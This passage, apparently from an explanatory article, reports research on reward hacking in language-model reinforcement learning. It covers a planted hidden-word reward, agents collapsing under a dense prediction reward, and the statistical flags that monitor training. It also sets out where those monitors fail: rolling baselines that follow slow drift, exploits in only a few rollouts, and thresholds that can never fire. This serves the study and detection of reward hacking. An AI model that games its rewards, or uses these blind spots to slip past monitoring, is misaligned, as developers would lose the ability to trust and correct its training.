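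In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained programming models on a seven-part reward that covered format, syntax, compilation, running without errors, passing all tests, similarity to a reference solution and speed. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.9 percent of test problems before training, 15.8 percent after GRPO and 24.1 percent after CorrGRPO. Across four programming benchmarks, the averages were 47.6, 47.3 and 51.5 percent. They also report gains in tool use and in agents' resistance to malicious instructions, although GRPO did slightly better with the largest model on one security benchmark. The experiments show that the scale of the update matters, but they did not test for reward hacking, so they don't show that CorrGRPO prevents exploits.

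### What normalising the total hides

GRPO's normalisation also discards information about how many components an answer satisfied. Liu and colleagues show this with two answers and two yes/no rewards, so each answer scores 0, 1 or 2 in total. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

| Total scores of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
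|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because this version of the standard deviation divides by n − 1. GDPO later rescales the advantages over the whole batch, which the table omits. GRPO gives the same advantages in all three rows. GDPO gives a stronger learning signal in the second row, where the better answer satisfies both rewards and the other satisfies neither. In the third row, both answers satisfy one of the rewards, so that reward doesn't vary and its normalised value is set to zero by convention. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, states this convention explicitly.

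Liu and colleagues give another case, in which three answers each total 1 because two satisfy only the first reward and one satisfies only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They claim that GDPO would not, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they still sum to zero. The policy gets no signal from either component, even though both vary.

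In the paper's first experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external tools. Its average accuracy was 17.9 percent before training, 30.2 percent after GRPO and 32.8 percent after GDPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 4.7, 76.3 and 80.7 percent, respectively.

A mathematics experiment is more informative about monitoring. It rewarded answers for being correct and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length goal was much easier, and under both methods the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. From then on, the length reward made up at least nearly half of the average reward but barely varied, so it could supply little of the learning signal. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply longer, while the average length reward stayed almost perfect.

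The researchers then tried to make length matter less. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with GDPO, though more answers ran over the limit.

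One likely reason the weight mattered so little under GRPO is that many groups contain only wrong answers or only right ones. In those groups, the correctness reward is constant, so all the variation in reward comes from length. Each answer's deviation from the group's mean reward and the group's standard deviation are then both proportional to the length reward's weight, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides one by the other to compute the advantage.

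### A small reward that took over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint by an independent researcher, examined this cancellation in agents based on Qwen3 models that carried out long household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents received 10 points for success and 0 for failure, which gives little guidance early in training. Wang therefore added a frequent, or dense, reward for predicting features of the next observation, such as the agent's location. Each step earned 0.1 times the change in the agent's prediction score, so over a whole attempt this reward could add or subtract at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success.

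The prediction reward was small, but GRPO magnified it whenever every attempt in a group failed. Every attempt then had the same success reward, so all the variation came from the prediction reward, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. Wang proves that if the prediction reward accounts for most of the spread in such a group, the advantage doesn't depend on that reward's coefficient. He confirmed this by training with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in failed groups reached between 7 and 9 at every coefficient, with no trend, and every run collapsed.

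The policy learned to stay in situations where it could predict what would happen next. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate peaked at 34 percent around training step 25, began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By then, the agent predicted perfectly but ran to the 50-step limit on its attempts without completing the task.

Wang then removed one ingredient at a time. The figures are average success rates over the last six evaluations of each run:

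| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| The same as the second row, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation was enough to prevent the collapse. In the last two rows, the prediction reward brought no benefit even when it was harmless. Normalising the rewards separately, as GDPO does, prevented collapse but gave lower success than ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward, so separate normalisation is not always safer. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division in their tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the required format. The division enlarges small rewards in groups where the larger ones are constant,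 which may help if the small reward is worth learning and do harm if it isn't.

Unlike in the usual picture of reward hacking, the total reward fell here as the agent stopped succeeding. An ordinary reward chart would have shown that something was wrong, but the prediction reward's share of the average reward would not have shown the cause. For an agent that succeeds half the time, success contributes about 5 points per attempt and prediction at most 0.1, or about 2 percent of the total.

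Wang argues that a dense reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it dominates the advantage. A further test partly supports this: random rewards with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, reduced success to 23.4 percent but did not lock it at zero. The criterion identified every collapse caused by an added reward in the study and wrongly flagged one other run. The runs logged only batch averages, so Wang did not measure the prediction reward's share of the spread directly, and nobody yet knows how well that share would have worked as an alarm.

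He did test a simpler warning rule, which triggered only when predictions were near-perfect, attempts ran close to the step limit and the policy's outputs had become less varied. After calibration on four collapsed runs, the rule flagged three others 13, 53 and 73 steps before they collapsed, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The rule is specific to this kind of failure, and most comparisons in the paper used a single random seed.

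### Agents with learned value functions

GRPO estimates the expected score from other rollouts. Many agents for games and robotics instead learn a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. For these agents, researchers can measure how each reward component affects a single decision.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a separate Q-function for each reward component. Their weighted sum is the ordinary Q-function:

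Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action, such as how hard to fire each engine. The agent improves its action by moving in the direction in which Q rises fastest, its gradient. To find the reward influence of component i, the method calculates this direction with and without the component and measures the distance between the two:

Iᵢ(s) = α‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the sum without component i, and α is the step size. Dividing component i's influence by the total influence of all components gives its share. Because the total Q-function is a weighted sum of the components' Q-functions, the difference inside the bars is the gradient of wᵢQᵢ. A component therefore has no influence if its predicted value is the same for every action, however large that value is. The paper's example is a component that contributes a lot of value but whose value is nearly the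 same for every action, much like the coding assistant's format reward.

In one demonstration, a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the forward reward, and the robot tended to stand still. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made faster early progress over ten trials. In a spacecraft-landing simulation, the reward for landing had almost no influence at first, while three rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. The researchers suggest that the agent may have relied too heavily on these three, which were only meant to guide it towards a landing.

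Reward influence accounts for future consequences and can show which component matters at a particular moment, such as when the robot is about to fall into a pit. Unlike the share of the learning signal, it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a component supports or opposes the others. It also depends on how accurate the learned predictions are. In the landing simulation, the agent sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, although that component can only be a penalty. Since GRPO trains no Q-function, the metric can't be calculated for most of the language-model systems discussed here.

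### A planted reward for one word

The AI company Prime Intellect set up a small experiment in which one component was a deliberate exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, for 100 steps with 128 answers in each batch. In most runs, the prompt asked for a short text that met several rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. A visible reward measured how well the answer followed these rules. A hidden reward, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the answer contained a particular word, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. With h as the hidden weight, the composite reward was

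R = (1 − h) × visible + h × hidden

The word has nothing to do with the task, so its frequency measures how far the hacking has progressed. In a real training run, the exploit would usually be hidden inside another component, such as the judge's rating, and nobody would log it separately.

The researchers tested whether rare behaviour is safe by asking for a story about an ancient forest, with no other rules, and rewarding a different word in each run.

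| Rewarded word | Answers containing it before training | Steps until half of answers did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still rising. At its starting frequency, the word would appear about once in every five batches, so GRPO could not reinforce it until it appeared by chance. Once it does, GRPO reinforces it strongly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that if a reward has only two values, and n₊ answers in a group succeed while n₋ fail, each success has an advantage of √(n₋/n₊). In a group of eight, a single success has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes has an advantage of 1. Other components that vary in the same group would reduce these figures.

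Prime Intellect concludes that there is no safe level of rarity. The table supports this for words with starting frequencies down to 0.16 percent, but a behaviour that never appears during training can't be rewarded. Training also affected unrewarded words. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the frequency of "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, apparently because the model moved towards a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits naturally into a forest tale, caused almost no such side effects.

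In a second set of runs, the hidden word stayed the same and the difficulty of the visible task changed.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
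| Average over seven rules | 0.72 rising to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking was fastest when the visible task was either impossible or already solved. In both cases the visible reward hardly varies, so the hidden reward supplies nearly all the learning signal, whatever its weight. The prediction reward did the same in Wang's failed groups. A moderately difficult task keeps the visible reward varying and slows hacking, although even the slowest run passed 50 percent before the end.

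For the same reason, some obvious countermeasures failed. The researchers added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which would exclude "silver", but this made the visible task so hard that hacking increased. They also told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Hacking then took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have made the model more likely to write "silver". The post gives a single figure for each setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

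### Why the variance peaks and then collapses

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups. At first, "silver" almost never appeared and the variance was close to zero. Over roughly 20 steps, the word spread to about half of the answers and the variance rose steeply. After liftoff, the researchers' term for the point where the frequency passes 50 percent and stays above it, the variance fell back towards zero. In every run where hacking occurred, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, and 34 to 58 percent of answers contained the word at the peak.

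This pattern follows from the arithmetic of a yes/no reward. Suppose a proportion p of the answers contain the word, so that the average hidden reward is p. These answers score 1 − p above the average, and the rest score p below it. The variance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is 0.0099 when 1 percent of answers contain the word, 0.25 when half do, and 0.0099 again when 99 percent do. Liftoff is defined as the point where p, the share of answers containing the word, passes one half, so the variance had to peak close to liftoff. The match is a good check on the measurements but isn't separate evidence about how hacking begins.

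The peak is also where the hidden reward has its largest effect on the policy update. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a simplified version of GRPO, that a group's update is largest when half of its answers succeed. In a group of eight, a single success has a larger advantage than each of four successes would, but the positive advantages add up to only 2.65, compared with 4 when four answers succeed.

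The formula describes variance within a group only if the word appears in answers at about the same rate for every prompt. If the policy always used the exploit on half of the prompts and never on the others, the overall rate would be 50 percent, but the variance within every group would be zero. The policy would then get no training signal to change its behaviour on either set of prompts.

Low variance can therefore mean that hacking has not started or that it is complete. An alarm that responds only to high variance has a limited window to detect the hack, which was a few dozen steps in these runs. For the planted word, the average distinguishes the two cases, since it is near 0 before the hack and near 1 afterwards. The coding assistant's format score is harder to interpret. Its average rose from 0.60 to 1.00, so if each check is pass or fail, its variance fell from about 0.24 to zero.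 These figures show that the policy learned to pass the check, but not whether it did so by writing well-formatted answers or by finding a loophole. The most useful answers to read are those saved from the middle of the rise, when the same prompt still produced both passing and failing answers that a reviewer could compare.

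## How do statistical flags work, and how often do they misfire?

A statistical flag is an automatic alert that compares the latest value of a reward-component statistic with a baseline and fires when the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Some teams use flags because a run with ten reward components and thousands of training steps produces more numbers than anyone can watch closely. Training runs often break the assumptions behind the comparison, so a flag can fire on a healthy run or miss a hacked one.

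### The z-score and its robust version

The most common measure is the z-score, which is a value's distance from the baseline mean, in baseline standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the latest value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity over the baseline period. Suppose each component's batch average had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the steps of the coding assistant's baseline period. The later test score of 0.42 is one standard deviation above its baseline of 0.40, so z = 1. The judge's rating rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and format from 0.60 to 1.00, so both have z = 20. A common rule flags any value with z above 3 or below −3, because values from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution fall in that range only 0.27 percent of the time. This rule would flag the judge's rating and format equally strongly, although learning the right format may be harmless.

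The σ in this formula is the standard deviation of batch averages over time, not the standard deviation of answers within a batch, which training logs usually report. If 100 independent answers have a standard deviation of 0.30, sampling alone gives their average a standard deviation of about 0.03. Using 0.30 as σ would make every z-score about ten times too small.

Extreme values in the baseline can also make outliers harder to detect. In an example from *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a guide for quality-control engineers, eight of ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two raise the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. When the mean and standard deviation come from the same n values, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values. A GRPO advantage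 is a z-score of this kind. In a group of eight answers it can't exceed 2.47, or 2.65 if the standard deviation divides by n, so a rule that flags advantages above 3 would never fire.

The robust version replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

M = 0.6745(x − median) / MAD

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data are normal. In the ten-number example the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, so the two outliers score 25.86 and 26.31. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging scores beyond 3.5, a cutoff they chose with the help of simulations. Nearly half the values can be extreme before the median and MAD break down.

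This resistance has drawbacks. If more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula fails, as it would for the coding assistant's format scores once every answer passes. A minority of unusual values also has little effect on the median. This makes the median a good reference point for judging individual rollouts, but a chart of the median rating would barely move if a tenth of the answers began to exploit the judge.

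Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat a flag as a reason to investigate. In one of their examples, an incorrectly set instrument produced four faulty readings out of 20, but only one looked odd (17.64, among values near 7.5). Similarly, a reviewer who investigates an unusual rollout can find an exploit that other rollouts use without receiving unusual scores.

### Small changes that persist

A z-score considers each step separately, although ten slightly high values in a row are more suspicious than one. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which comes from factory quality control, adds up the excess:

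Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, offsets ordinary variation. The test fires when C exceeds a limit such as 5. Suppose the judge's rating rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and stays there. The average z-score is then 1, so each step adds about 0.5 to C and the test fires after about ten steps. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

Engineers compare such tests by their average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of samples before an out-of-control signal. For a shift of one standard deviation, documentation for the statistics software SigmaXL gives an average of 9.93 samples for a CUSUM chart and 43.89 for the plain 3-standard-deviation rule. The CUSUM chart flags a small genuine improvement just as quickly, and it depends heavily on an accurate baseline mean. If that mean is too low by more than k standard deviations, the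 sum keeps growing even when nothing changes.

A change-point test uses data from a past stretch of training to estimate when a statistic changed. For each candidate step, it compares the statistic's average before and after that step, then divides the difference by the amount that noise would typically produce. The step with the largest result is the estimated start of the change. Because the test tries many splits, it needs a higher threshold than a single comparison would.

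This test works well for an abrupt change, such as someone replacing the judge, but it can give a misleading result when the change is gradual. If a component rises in a straight line from step 0 to step 1,000, the averages before and after the split differ by the same amount wherever the split falls. The noise in that difference is smallest when the two parts are equally long, so the test picks step 500, even though nothing in particular happened there.

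When hacking develops gradually, its estimated onset can depend on the chosen thresholds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and estimated when hacking began using 12 pairs of thresholds. Each pair had one threshold for the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and one for the share of high-scoring answers that used the exploit. When the judge favoured a rigid output format, the estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. The exploit took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers. In a run where the judge rewarded self-praise, the estimates ranged only from step 478 to step 492.

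### Two clusters of rewards

If some answers use an exploit and others don't, their rewards may form two clusters. Hartigan's dip test checks for this using the cumulative curve, which gives the proportion of answers at or below each reward. The test finds the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution, and the largest vertical gap between the two curves is the dip. It calculates a p-value, the probability that a single-peaked reference distribution would produce a dip at least this large.

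The open-source monitoring library rlwatch uses this test alongside a simpler check on variance. According to rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, the detector skips the first 50 steps by default and calculates a fixed baseline variance from the next 20. It issues a warning when the reward variance exceeds 3 times the baseline and a critical alert above 6 times, which correspond to 1.7 and 2.4 times the baseline standard deviation. The detector also collects up to 200 individual rewards and issues a warning if the dip test's p-value is below 0.05. The dip test does not run if the user supplies only the standard deviation of the rewards.

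These settings are the developer's choices, and nobody has shown that they separate hacked runs from healthy ones. Users can change the variance multiplier, the warm-up period and the p-value threshold, as rlwatch's *Configuration* explains. The launch post for version 0.3.0 demonstrates the library on entropy collapse, in which a model begins to repeat itself, but doesn't report how accurate the reward-hacking flags are.

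For a pass/fail reward, the variance ratio depends heavily on the starting pass rate. As with the planted word "silver", a pass rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p). If the pass rate rises from 2 to 50 percent, the variance rises from 0.0196 to 0.25, a factor of 12.8. This triggers a critical alert even if every pass is honest. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* gives the variance within groups of g answers as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. The factor (g − 1)/g depends only on the group size, so the ratio would be the same.

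A run that starts with a 10 percent pass rate, by contrast, can never trigger the variance warning, however the policy raises its pass rate. Its baseline variance is 0.09, and the largest possible variance is 0.25, which is only 2.8 times as high and below the warning threshold. The coding assistant's format check starts at 60 percent, so the policy could also exploit it completely without triggering the warning. Raising the multiplier for sparse pass/fail rewards, as rlwatch recommends, reduces false alarms but makes the check less sensitive.

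The dip test can flag rewards even when no hacking has occurred. Pass/fail rewards form two clusters whenever some answers pass and others fail, and a buffer that mixes easy and hard prompts may do the same. The test also has difficulty detecting a small group of exploiting answers, since four among 200 change the cumulative curve by at most 2 percentage points.

Another open-source tool, *Reward Hacking Detector*, applies nearly the opposite rule to rlwatch's variance check. It flags a metric if the mean rises while the standard deviation in the second half of the record is less than half that in the first half. An honest improvement from 50 to 98 percent on individual pass/fail scores meets this condition because the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.14. Both tools could therefore flag a policy that honestly improves from 2 percent to 50 and then to 98.

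The same tool looks for rapid growth by averaging the percentage changes from one value to the next. This average can be high even when the score isn't growing. If a score alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, the changes are +200 and −67 percent, which average about +67 percent. The tool assigns its highest severity level to average growth above 40 percent.

### Honest learning looks like an anomaly

Suppose the coding assistant learns to write better code, which raises its test score from 0.50 to 0.60 over 200 steps. With a baseline standard deviation of 0.02, this gives z = 5, which chance would produce less than once in a million checks. The flag correctly shows that the average has changed, but training is supposed to change it, so a large z-score against early training is not by itself evidence of hacking.

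rlwatch's *Detectors* lists an alert for this kind of movement, which fires when the mean reward moves in one direction for 50 steps and by more than 0.1. rlwatch's *Playbook* calls such a drift "genuinely ambiguous" and advises users to read the model's outputs before deciding whether to act.

One remedy is detrending, or subtracting an expected learning curve and calculating z-scores from what remains. A straight line fitted to these 200 steps would remove a rise of 0.0005 per step and bring the z-score back to about 0. But it would also remove the rise from an exploit that grew at a steady 0.0005 per step, such as adding ever more flattering comments for the judge. Subtracting the curve from a clean run instead avoids this problem but requires a second, comparable run.

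Projecting the line forward is also risky, because learning usually slows down. After another 400 steps, the line predicts a test score of 0.80. If the assistant had levelled off at 0.65 without any reward hacking, its z-score relative to the line would be −7.5.

### Ten thousand chances to be wrong

Checking ten components at each of 1,000 steps means 10,000 checks. Suppose a check flags any value more than 3 standard deviations from the baseline mean. If values are normally distributed and the baseline is known exactly, each check has a 0.27 percent chance of a false alarm, so a run in which nothing changes would produce about 27 false alarms on average. If the baseline mean and standard deviation are estimated from 20 independent steps, errors in those estimates raise the expected number to about 86.

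Iglewicz and Hoaglin make the same point with the largest value in a sample. A single draw from a standard normal distribution has a 0.135 percent chance of being 3 or higher. The chance rises to 5.3 percent for the largest of 40 draws and 12.6 percent for the largest of 100.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that chance at 5 percent over 10,000 checks, each check may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.0005 percent, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations. The cost depends on the size of the change:

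| Lasting shift in the average | Average wait at a threshold of 3 | Average wait at about 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 44 checks | more than 5,000 checks |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 checks | about 190 checks |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 check | 1 or 2 checks |

The stricter threshold still detects large jumps almost immediately, but a small lasting shift could go unnoticed for the whole run. Requiring two consecutive values beyond 3 on the same side would instead reduce the expected number of false alarms from 27 to about 0.04, but only if consecutive values are independent.

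Limiting the number of alerts doesn't make any individual check more accurate. By default, rlwatch does not repeat an alert from the same detector at the same severity within 100 steps, and it sends at most 50 alerts per run. A false warning at step 200 would therefore suppress a correct warning from the same detector at step 250, but not a critical alert.

### When neighbouring steps are similar

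Each update changes the policy only slightly, so rewards at neighbouring steps may be above or below their average together. Dashboards that smooth their curves increase this similarity. If the correlation between one step and the next is ρ, and the correlation over longer gaps falls off as ρ², ρ³ and so on, a long window of n steps contains about as much information about the average as

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

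independent steps. With ρ = 0.9, this effective sample size is n/19. The average is then √19, or about 4.4, times as uncertain as the formula for independent steps suggests, and ignoring the correlation overstates its z-score by the same factor.

Suppose the judge's rating averages 0.503 over 400 steps, compared with a known baseline of 0.500. If the standard deviation is 0.02 and the steps are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.02/√400 = 0.001, which gives z = 3. But if consecutive steps have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the 400 steps carry only as much information about the average as about 21 independent ones. The standard error is then about 0.0044, and z is roughly 0.7. A detector that ignored the correlation and flagged any average with z above 3 or below −3 would flag about half of all 400-step windows in a run where nothing had changed.

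The same correlation also makes short baselines underestimate the variance. Over 20 neighbouring steps, the measured variance is on average less than half the true variance, because the values have had little time to change. Later values then look more extreme than they are, even when the detector examines them one at a time.

Using the effective sample size corrects the z-score of a long average, but the detector then needs about 19 times as many steps to reach the same precision. ρ is also hard to estimate during learning, because a steady trend makes neighbouring values look highly correlated. If an exploit causes the trend, the correction may count it as background variation and make the alarm less sensitive to it. Detrending first brings back the drawbacks of that method.

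### A rolling baseline can follow the drift

Detectors can freeze their baseline early in training or use a rolling baseline, which is updated from recent steps. A rolling baseline adapts to legitimate learning and still catches sudden jumps, but it can miss a slow change entirely.

Suppose a component drifts upwards by 0.0005 per step, with noise of 0.02, and its baseline is the previous 100 steps. The middle of that window is about 50 steps in the past, so the latest value is on average only 0.025 above the baseline mean. The drift also raises the window's standard deviation to about 0.025. The z-score therefore stays near 1 while the component gains 0.5 over 1,000 steps. Noise would still push the z-score past 3 about seven times in those 1,000 steps, but that is hard to distinguish from the roughly three false alarms expected without drift.

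The average reward may have drifted even more slowly in the format experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, where the exploit earned a bonus of 0.5. If the exploit's use across all answers had risen by 10 percentage points in 140 steps, as it did among high-scoring answers, the average reward would have risen by 0.05, or about 0.00036 per step. With the same noise and window as above, the z-score would stay near 0.8.

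rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* describes this weakness in a detector that tracks KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. By default, the detector compares each value with the last 100 steps and issues a warning at 3 standard deviations and a critical alert at 4.5. The documentation says that this baseline will "silently follow slow drift" and offers a frozen one as an option. The default remains rolling for compatibility with earlier versions.

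With a baseline frozen before the drift began, the component's average would reach z = 3 after 120 steps and z = 25 after 1,000. Noise would usually trigger the first flag sooner. But a test score that improved by 0.0005 per step through genuine learning would get the same z-scores. According to the documentation, a frozen baseline becomes more sensitive late in long runs.

Running both kinds of baseline would catch jumps and slow drifts, but it would require more checks and produce more false alarms. The alert for a steadily moving mean would miss this component's drift, because the component gains only 0.025 in 50 steps and noise of 0.02 would interrupt any unbroken rise long before it reached 0.1.

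### A few extreme rollouts

Even a perfectly calibrated test of an average can miss an exploit that appears in only a few rollouts. Suppose the judge's ratings of the coding assistant's individual answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Some answers then contain an exploit that always earns a rating of 1.00. As before, the batch average has a baseline standard deviation of 0.02.

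| Answers using the exploit | Average rating | z-score of the average | Variance relative to baseline | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 2 percent of answers use the exploit, the other 98 percent keep the average almost unchanged. The 95th percentile also hardly moves, because fewer than 5 percent of answers use the exploit, but the 99th percentile reaches the maximum. rlwatch's variance warning would fire only once about 9 percent of answers used the exploit. As the planted words showed, GRPO can reinforce an exploit well before then.

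Microsoft's January 2026 post *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* reports a related pattern in training agents that use external tools. Aditya Challapally, who leads research on this kind of training for the company's Copilot agents, separated text that the model generated after a tool call from text it generated without one. For each token, he took the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under a reference policy. He then tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute values of these logarithms.

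In text-only contexts, this percentile stayed fairly stable or fell during training. After tool calls, it grew steadily, while the overall loss, reward, entropy (a measure of how varied the outputs are) and KL divergence stayed stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

Challapally's explanation is that tools bring the agent into situations where the reference policy gives some tokens very low probabilities, which can make the probability ratio very large. For example, if the policy gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.001, the ratio is 20. The variance of the update depends on the square of this ratio, here 400, so a few tokens can affect the update disproportionately. As training goes on, more of the data comes from these situations.

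The result shows that aggregate metrics can miss a growing tail, but it is not evidence about detecting reward hacking, because the post covers unstable training and reports token log-ratios rather than reward components. Challapally designed the reproduction's small, short experiments for clarity rather than statistical power, and he does not claim that the numerical effects are universal or that metrics cross their thresholds in a particular order.

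Microsoft's approach of splitting the data by context and tracking percentiles could also work for reward components. The coding assistant's team could chart the 99th percentile of the judge's ratings separately for answers with many comments and answers with few. Each extra chart would add another check, and extreme percentiles are noisy in small groups. In a batch of 128 answers, the 99th percentile lies between the second- and third-highest scores, so a few odd answers can determine it.

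## How well have proposed detectors performed?

Researchers can measure a detector's performance only on episodes or training runs where they already know whether reward hacking occurred. They can then report its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of hacked episodes it catches. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. One study reports these figures for games and simulated robots. Another measures how accurately detectors identify when hacking began in language models trained on a judge's ratings.

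### Six detectors for games and simulated robots

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran five reinforcement-learning algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated-robot tasks, three grid mazes and three environments designed to elicit reward hacking. They collected 15,247 training episodes, each one attempt at a task. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3 percent involved reward hacking. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

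Each episode had a proxy reward and a separate score for the true objective. A panel of three researchers and two industry practitioners chose the true objectives, such as completing the game in Atari and using energy efficiently in the robot tasks. The detection system combined six detectors:

| Detector | What it measures | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy reward to true reward | The ratio's divergence from normal exceeds 0.3 |
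| Proxy optimisation | Correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 timesteps | The correlation is more than 0.5 below the expected value |
| Reward tampering | Ten statistics of the reward, including its mean, variance and trend | An anomaly score exceeds the 90th percentile of the training data |
| Objective misalignment | Sequences of three actions | The actions are unusual by more than 2 standard deviations |
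| Exploitation patterns | The episode's score | The score is far outside the usual range |
| Wireheading | Checksums and system calls | A program alters the reward or accesses its code without permission |

A weighted vote combined the six results, giving more weight to detectors that were more confident or had been more accurate before. On the expert-labelled episodes, the vote had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. Shihab and colleagues also removed one detector at a time and tried several simpler methods:

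| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six detectors | 78.4% | 81.7% | 0.80 |
| Without specification gaming | 72.1% | 79.8% | 0.76 |
| Without proxy optimisation | 73.4% | 78.5% | 0.76 |
| Without any one of the other four | 76.8–77.9% | 80.4–81.3% | 0.79–0.80 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 72.4% | 67.1% | 0.70 |
| Isolation Forest | 70.1% | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| One-class SVM | 68.7% | 62.3% | 0.65 |
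| Random forest | 61.2% | 58.9% | 0.60 |
| Ratio threshold | 42.3% | 65.1% | 0.51 |

The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct ordinary episodes and flags those it reconstructs badly. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around ordinary episodes, using the same ten reward statistics as the tampering detector. The random forest learned from the experts' labels and from features that the six detectors also use. Surprisingly, it did worse than methods that had no labels of hacked episodes, and the paper doesn't explain why. It may have done worse because the researchers held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing, and the patterns it had learned did not carry over to them.

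The ratio threshold did better than flagging every episode, which would give an F1 of 0.35, but more than half of its alarms were false. The paper doesn't define the ratio. It is probably proxy reward divided by true reward, the only ratio the paper discusses, so the poor result isn't direct evidence about flags based on component shares.

### The true reward as an input

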